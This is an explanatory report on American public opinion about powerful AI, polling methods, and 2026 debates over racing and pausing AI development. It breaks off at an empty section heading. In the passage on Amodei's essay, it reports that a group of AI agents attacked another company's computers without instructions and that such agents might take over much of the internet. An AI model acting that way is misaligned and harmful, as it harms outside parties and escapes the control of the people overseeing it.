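# Does the public want powerful AI, and can concern be turned into demand for safety?

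## What would it mean for the public to want powerful AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing computer programs or recognising a face in a photograph. Most people know it through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer typed messages in ordinary language. Some of the companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build AI far more capable than anything now on the market. They and their allies often defend this work by saying that the public wants it. The claim is hard to test as it stands, because a person can want a chatbot without wanting its more powerful successors, and because buying a product, approving of it and voting for it are different acts.

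### Tools, AGI and superintelligence

Chatbots and programs that help chemists search for new drugs are tools. Someone gives them a task, looks at the result and decides what to do with it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, but the term has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading system in 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories, though much stronger systems have appeared since.

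Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition: a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It is one of several rival definitions collected in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). No single educated adult would meet it, because it covers the work of every specialist.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, launched a public statement against building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's slightly lower threshold, AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". "Powerful AI" is a looser term for AI at or beyond the level of human experts across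 most intellectual work, which includes superintelligence and the more demanding versions of AGI. All these definitions require breadth, because ordinary tools already beat people at particular tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues described the systems of 2025 as narrower than educated humans overall but far smarter at some things.

The term "superintelligence" has recently become more ambiguous in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI of every kind (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explained that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals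 that people set. That definition would cover a program that suggests films. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told his state's agencies to keep the old term. Poll respondents who have heard the president use the phrase may take a question about superintelligence to be about ChatGPT, so answers from before and after September 2026 may not be comparable unless the pollster defined the term.

### Buying, approving and voting

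Market demand is people's willingness to use or pay for a product. Subscriptions and usage figures can measure it only for products that exist. Nobody can buy superintelligence yet, so sales of existing AI products don't by themselves show that people want it. Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices a "revealed preference," and such inferences also have limits.

Opinion surveys record stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked. These can move in the opposite direction from use. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares polls including one by Quinnipiac University in March 2026. According to that poll's title, Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured.

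Political demand is pressure on officials from voters who will reward or punish them over an issue. An opinion alone doesn't create that pressure, because a voter may dislike AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Political scientists therefore ask about an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues.

Psychologists have long distinguished what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They warn that someone who supports a use of AI may not intend to use it, and that someone who opposes it may never let this affect their vote. There is also far more evidence about what people think of AI than about how they feel or what they would do because of it.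 In a database of 189 studies of public opinion on AI, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 4% with emotions and 7% with behaviour.

A nurse might use a chatbot every day to draft letters and check her daughter's algebra. She might also hope that AI will help researchers find a treatment for her father's Parkinson's disease, yet vote to forbid building superintelligence because she believes nobody knows how to control it. These attitudes are consistent because they concern three different things. She is a customer of the company that sells the chatbot, and a campaigner against superintelligence could also truthfully count her as a supporter. If a pollster asked whether she is "for AI", her answer would depend on which of the three she thought of first.

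Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, holds this position. He wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but calls superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. He uses "powerful" to describe tools, so someone can want powerful AI without wanting superintelligence. Whether this position involves a trade-off depends on whether superintelligence is in fact unnecessary. If specialised research tools can produce the treatment for Parkinson's, the nurse gives up nothing by opposing superintelligence. If only a superintelligent system could find it, she has to weigh her father's health against a danger to everyone. She could still consistently oppose building it, but a survey that never put the trade-off to her would not have measured her view of it. Her opposition may also be conditional. The statement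 Moore signed asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can go ahead safely, and strong public support.

Someone can also want powerful AI to be built without using AI themselves. For example, a retired general might never open a chatbot and still want his country to build superintelligence before a rival does.

### Who builds powerful AI, and what counts as a safety measure

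The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; the main Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some state their goals openly. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. They anticipate superintelligence but propose limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

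"Safety measures" covers a range of constraints on such companies, and most have a current American example. Several of these examples are in the three bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described in early December 2026. None of the bills had become law by then.

- **Testing** means checking a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots) before the companies use or release them.
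- **Outside audit** means that an independent body examines the developer's own safety work. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- **Licensing** makes release depend on permission. Under the MONITOR Act a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI itself once argued for licensing, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls.
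- **Limits on pace** restrict how fast AI improves. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing body, CAISI, hold companies to bounds on the growth of their models' capabilities. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on something related, with safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.
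- **Bans** forbid a kind of system altogether, for good or until its makers meet some condition. The Future of Life Institute's statement asks for one, and so does Senator Bernie Sanders, who in December 2026 called on Congress to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence.

A person can favour testing and audits because they want powerful AI and want it to work. Only a ban, or a strict enough limit on the pace of development, conflicts with building it. Support for "regulation" or "safety" in a poll is therefore weak evidence of whether people want powerful AI.

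### How a survey supports a claim about the public

Pollsters who question a few thousand people and report what "Americans" think rely on random selection. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random so that every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being included. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen home addresses. Quinnipiac University dials randomly generated telephone numbers. Apart from the effect of people refusing to take part, the sample then differs from the population only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

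That allowance is the margin of error. If a share p of a simple random sample of n people gives a certain answer, the margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and in roughly 95 of every 100 such samples the true share will lie within that distance of the measured one. For 3,488 people split evenly on a question, the formula gives 1.7 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a survey of that size in June 2026 gives 1.8, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a February survey of 5,119 people gives 1.6. The published margins are a little wider than the formula's because real surveys are not simple random samples. Since n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. It also means that figures for small groups are much rougher than the headline: for 500 respondents under 30, say, the formula gives 4.4 points.

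The margin of error covers only random sampling error. In Pew's June survey, 86% of the panel members it approached took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. If the other 97% think differently about AI, a larger sample will not correct the resulting bias.

Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age, education and party. In an invented example, graduates are 60% of the sample but 40% of the population, and 40% of graduates and 60% of everyone else worry about AI. Before weighting, 48% of the sample worry. Counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half raises the figure to 52%. Weighting fails when people who answer differ from people of the same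 age, education and party who don't, for instance by being keener on technology.

People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often through an advertisement and for a small reward, rather than being selected at random. In December 2023, one opt-in poll made headlines by finding that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew asked its randomly selected panel the identically worded question and found 3%. Roser cites this case as his reason for excluding opt-in polls on AI from his comparison.

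Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes errors of this kind to "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic. In an earlier Pew opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare views the most. If they make up a tenth of a sample, a view that 3% of people hold will appear to have nearly 13% support, while one that half of people hold will rise only to 55%. An opt-in poll that finds a large majority worried about AI is thus less suspect than one that finds a small group of young enthusiasts. Pew itself acknowledges that opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods for some purposes, including election polling.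 Despite their flaws, opt-in polls dominate the academic literature on AI. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

Even with a perfect sample, a poll's result depends on the question, and the choice of answers can move it by more than any margin of error. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 9% were more excited and 37% chose "equally both". When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. Some of the gap between 9% and 34% comes from the different subjects of the two questions, but much of it probably comes from Pew offering a middle answer. Leaving the middle group out of a report can also mislead readers. In a British official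 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 28% saw more risk than benefit in AI, 14% saw more benefit than risk, and 43% thought the two equal. Reporting only the first two figures would suggest a two-to-one majority for risk and omit the largest group.

Many people have no settled view on AI. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a third of Americans chose "not sure" when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally. She compared them to undecided voters. A survey without that option pushes them to give an opinion, and an agree-or-disagree format pushes them towards "agree", because people who are unsure or confused tend to give the positive answer. A pollster could use that tendency to inflate support for banning superintelligence or, by reversing the statement, for building it.

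Most of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used are about AI in general, so each respondent has to decide whether that means a chatbot, a tool for developing cancer drugs or a machine smarter than any human.

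## How is "people want it" used to justify racing?

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rival companies or countries are doing so. Its defenders say that users are asking for more, that people need the cures and growth AI will bring, that the nation must beat China, or that powerful AI is coming anyway. They seldom say outright that the public wants superintelligence. They often mix these four claims, although each needs different evidence.

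### What developers, investors and officials say

Sam Altman of OpenAI has made the claim about users most directly. In a post on X in November 2025, he defended the company's spending on computing power by citing how much people were using AI and how much more they would like to use it. In a clip that spread in May 2026, he predicted that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, according to Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter*. Altman has a commercial interest in that forecast, and he has also complained of weak demand. Maney's *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins* (2026) quotes him calling AI's spread "surprisingly slow" and reports that he had expected less resistance. The unmet demand and the slow spread could both be real if heavy users keep hitting their limits while many other people hold back.

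The claim about cures and growth concerns what people need, whether or not they have asked for it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, writing that slowing AI down will cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

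Politicians prefer to speak of national need. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", an outcome he called a threat to every American (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman made a similar argument in a Washington Post article in July 2024, writing that the world would get either a democratic AI or an authoritarian one, with "no third option" (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, 2024).

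The claim that AI is coming anyway is not evidence that the public wants it, because the claim would be just as strong if everybody opposed AI. Amodei relies on a version of it when he writes that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money and regulation changes what makes money.

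### The argument, step by step

Together these claims form an argument that a developer can use against anyone who asks it to stop:

1. People want what powerful AI would give them, such as cures, wealth and national security.
2. If one developer stops, another will supply it.
3. So a developer that stops gives up a great deal and gains nothing in safety.

Public opinion is directly relevant to the first premise. The premise seems true as written, since few people would turn down a cure for cancer. But it supports racing only if people want these things soon enough to accept the risks of building powerful AI at racing speed. A patient could want the cure and still prefer to wait five more years for a safer route to it.

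Surveys of the public can't establish the second premise, that rivals would continue if one company stopped. Whether Google or DeepSeek would carry on after OpenAI stopped depends on their money, their supply of chips, their intentions and the law. Of these, voters can affect only the law. If they got Congress to stop every American developer at the same time, the premise would no longer hold within the United States, and the argument would depend on foreign rivals.

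The conclusion has a problem even if both premises hold, because a developer can't claim both that its work is indispensable to patients and that its absence would make no difference. If another developer would supply the same cures at the same time, patients lose nothing when one company stops, and the losses fall on that company's staff and shareholders. If stopping would delay the cures, it would probably delay the dangers too, which is a benefit.

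Defenders can avoid this by arguing that it matters who builds powerful AI first, since a careful company may handle it better than a reckless one, and a democracy better than a dictatorship. This argument is more serious and much closer to Amodei's actual view. But it depends on the character of rivals, and it would hold even if people didn't want powerful AI at all.

Many people in the industry describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts, questioned that description in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that if the AI being built may kill the winner as well, racing may not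 be in anyone's interest, even when the other side races.

In an invented example, a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If one side stops, the other can be more careful, and the risk falls to 15%.

- If a rival's safe victory is worth 80 to the side that stopped, racing yields 0.7 × (100 + 80)/2 = 63 and stopping yields 0.85 × 80 = 68. Stopping is better even though the rival carries on.
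- If a rival's safe victory is worth only 40, racing yields 49 and stopping yields 34, so racing is better.

Whether racing is justified depends on how much it adds to the danger and how bad it would be for the rival to win. Polling can help with the second question, at least by showing how much people mind who wins. The public has little obvious reason to care whether OpenAI or Anthropic builds powerful AI first, but it may care a great deal whether the United States or China does. That would make the argument for racing stronger between countries than between American companies.

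### The case for speed

Delay is harmful if powerful AI would do what its developers expect. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. Suppose, generously, that powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 20 million preventable deaths.

By the same figures, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The 20 million deaths are 0.25% of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the only lives this calculation counts. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that waiting would not reduce it, should want speed. Amodei puts great weight on the benefits but still favours slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

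A pause might also last longer than intended. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now could have that result. It attributes recent progress mainly to rapidly growing investment, which would be hard to restart once investors were scared off. The post concedes that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would continue. This suggests that a pause would delay superintelligence, perhaps by a long time, rather than prevent it.

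In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

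Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide pause would probably fail, and that the global institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This objection is strongest against a long global ban and has little force against a company slowing its own work or a national testing law. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, favours building the ability to restrain AI but warns supporters that the drawbacks of particular ways of using that ability could still outweigh the benefits.

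Some writers think it is safer for the leading companies to move fast. Caution takes money and time, and a company that is well ahead can spare more of both. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would then take bigger risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. His argument depends on the leaders using their lead to be more careful, and competition gives them a reason not to.

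In her 2022 essay Grace also disputed the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Scientists and governments have restrained human cloning, for example, and in the 1970s biologists paused some of their own recombinant DNA experiments. These cases show that restraint is possible, but AI is harder to restrain because it has far more money behind it than cloning or early genetic engineering did. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

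### Company leaders call for a slower pace

In 2026, several of the people racing to build powerful AI began asking for help to slow the race. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That week, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules.

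Staff went further than their employers. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to develop the means to control the pace of AI progress. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios, 2026).

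Amodei published his essay six days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked another company's computers without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

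1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step by itself. For the other steps, it wanted its competitors to join and the government to help, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said they agreed with Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support.

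Trump refused, saying that "guardrails" were possible but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not materialise. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the next day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, during a conference and called the warnings "a hoax". Huang, whose company sells the chips the race depends on, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

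Sacks suspected that the companies wanted protection from lawsuits and rules that would hamper newer rivals. Karpf, whose politics are very different, also distrusts Amodei, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. Amodei himself writes that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. His proposal suits Anthropic's interests, although that doesn't make his fears insincere or mistaken. The prospect of America keeping its lead also helps explain why Beijing might be wary. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

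OpenAI's lobbying is another reason to doubt that companies build AI because the public wants it. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, Altman wrote that the fear of AI was justified and that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compares these statements with OpenAI's record of opposing a California safety bill, pressing the European Union to weaken its AI Act and backing an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. A company that built AI because the public wanted it would have less reason to resist the laws through which the public expresses its wishes.

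The White House took some action after September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with a voluntary accord that encourages steps like his first one, and with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast AI is developed.

### Should one company stop alone?

In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great promise without arguing for it.

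By then, people who agree that the danger is serious were divided over whether safety-minded AI companies should stop on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander began the dispute on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which criticises a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander supports a global pause but thinks the world should prepare for failing to get one. In that case, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop near the end of the race and use their lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A six-month lead would give them six months to study systems close to superintelligence, and he expects researchers to learn more from those than from today's systems. He argues that the companies would lose that lead if they stopped now.

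Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees little practical difference between Alexander's plan and ordinary racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Alexander's plan differs in that the leaders are supposed to stop before the end, but outsiders would have to trust that promise until the last moment, when the leaders would be most tempted to break it.

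Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause by one company. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped training more capable models, on terms it sets itself. Its researchers would move to alignment and to improving existing products. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training.

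Irving doubts that Anthropic's offer to pause if others do is easier than pausing first, even though Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody accepts. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first gives its rivals something definite to respond to, and the length of the pause limits what it loses.

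The main uncertainty is whether rivals or governments would respond. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the usual objection to a pause, that a less cautious company would overtake Anthropic, ignores the effect on governments. It notes that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. This shows that one company's actions can prompt an official to speak, but it is weak evidence that a pause would lead China, or even Meta, to stop training models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's point that much of the hope lies in worlds without a global pause, but expects moderate versions of SURA to help in those worlds too.

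The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Amodei on 1 December in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The reply recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, development would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time.

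Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Anthropic had agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing a major training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months. These are median estimates from an uncertain model, but they suggest that the steps Anthropic has taken on its own barely slow the race.

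## What do people think of AI and its pace?

When the heads of AI companies began calling for a slower pace in 2026, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. Since at least 2021, more of them had been worried about AI than excited about it. People in many other countries are more positive about AI. Most of the polls ask only about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of what people think about AI that nobody has built yet.

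### Five American surveys

Roser's comparison covers five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples. Each found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the positive share depended heavily on which answers the pollster offered. The table gives four of the questions. The Pew Research Center figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which describes a survey Gallup runs with Bentley University. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people twice. Roser used the later round, while the table uses the earlier one, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

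| Pollster | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, equally both, or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May, 3,270 | AI does more harm than good, equal amounts, or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March, 1,330 | AI's impact on the country over ten years: negative, equally both, or positive | 42% | 32% | 17% |
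| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March, 1,397 | AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions are the easiest to compare, because both have people weigh harm against good. Gallup let people choose "equal amounts", and just over half did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option. Its share for "more good" was 25 points higher than Gallup's, and its share for "more harm" was 16 points higher. If the two samples held the same views, about three in five of the people who would have chosen the middle answer chose "more good" when it wasn't available. The overall balance stayed negative because people who picked a side even with a middle answer available chose "more harm" by more than four to one. The comparison is rough, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, two months earlier, and asked what AI would do rather than what it does now.

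Both 9% and 34% are fair estimates of how many Americans view AI favourably. The 9% are people who chose a favourable answer over a mixed one, while the 34% also includes people who see both good and harm in AI but lean towards good when pressed.

Strong opinions of AI are even more lopsided. In the fifth survey in Roser's comparison, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Ipsos questioned 2,545 people for the survey on 9–13 October, on behalf of ABC News and The Washington Post.

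### Changes since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026. The jump in concern coincided with the rise of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT's rise is the most likely cause, though yearly polls aren't enough to prove it.

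The comparison with 2021 is also flawed because Pew worded its question differently that year. As Roser points out, it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Respondents may have found that description less worrying than the term "AI" alone.

In Gallup's polling, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans have cooled towards AI over the past year, as Gallup's title states, but only to about their 2023 level. Neither series shows general hostility to AI growing every year.

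Opinion has shifted more within age groups. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited; by 2026, 55% did. Over the same period their excitement fell from 25% to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern rose from 41% in 2021 to 59% in 2023, then fell to 47% in 2026. The national figure has stayed flat since 2023 partly because young adults grew more worried while people aged 50 to 64 grew less worried.

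Gallup found the same change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year. These figures give no reason to expect opposition to fade as the young replace the old.

Pew's most recent survey questioned 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before thought AI was moving too fast. The shares who expected it to harm the environment and schools had risen sharply, and young adults drove that rise. Opinion on these specific questions worsened during 2026, even though answers to Pew's broad question about concern and excitement had barely changed by June.

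### Is AI moving too fast?

In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked a similar question on 24–28 September, after Amodei had published his essay and Trump had rejected a slowdown. Of the 2,140 respondents, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

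The AP-NORC and Pew polls differ too much to show whether a summer of alarming news changed opinion. Very few of AP-NORC's respondents gave no opinion, whereas one in six of Pew's were unsure. Among those who took a position, three-quarters of Pew's respondents said "too quickly", compared with two-thirds of AP-NORC's. Pew's October survey is a better guide because it compared Pew's own results over time, and it found that more people than before thought AI was moving too fast.

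The answers on pace are the most direct evidence on whether the public supports racing. Even if everyone content with the current pace counts as a supporter, supporters make up about a third of adults in AP-NORC's poll and a fifth in Pew's. But the questions are worded too broadly to show what people want slowed. A parent alarmed by chatbots in classrooms and a programmer alarmed by the prospect of superintelligence would both answer "too quickly", though slowing the training of new models would do little to address the parent's concern.

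AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. Eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave that rating to each of those aims and to promoting technological innovation, but the parties were further apart on protecting the environment and competing with other countries. Many people evidently want both innovation and control, and they could rate both as important without choosing between them.

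### Hopes and fears

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, medical research and discoveries was the only area where most Americans (57%) expected AI to have a positive impact. The next highest figures were 24% for the effectiveness of government, 22% for the creative arts and 19% for the economy. Only 17% expected a positive impact on mental health, 14% on household utility costs and 5% on relations between the United States and China.

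Although people hope AI will lead to new treatments, most are uncomfortable with it providing care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found in June that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. About half thought it would worsen relations between patients and doctors, while about three in ten thought it could improve access to care. People were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

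So when Amodei talks about curing diseases, he is appealing to something Americans do hope for. But that hope is compatible with specialised tools that researchers supervise. Nothing in these answers suggests that people want AI to replace researchers or doctors.

Work is the most common worry. In June, 71% of Pew's respondents expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, while 5% expected more jobs. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Annenberg put the figure at 41%, but it asked about losing hours as well as losing a job.

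The same gap appears in questions about AI's effects in general. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally and 23% expected it to be good. Much of Americans' pessimism is about what AI will do to other people, and usage figures could fail to reflect that worry at all.

People also have more personal fears about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. According to Pew Research Center, adults under 30 largely believe that AI will make human connection and creativity harder to find. People also worry about losing control of AI, even when a poll doesn't suggest it to them. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that many respondents to a Public First poll in several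 countries described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

### Rules and the people who would write them

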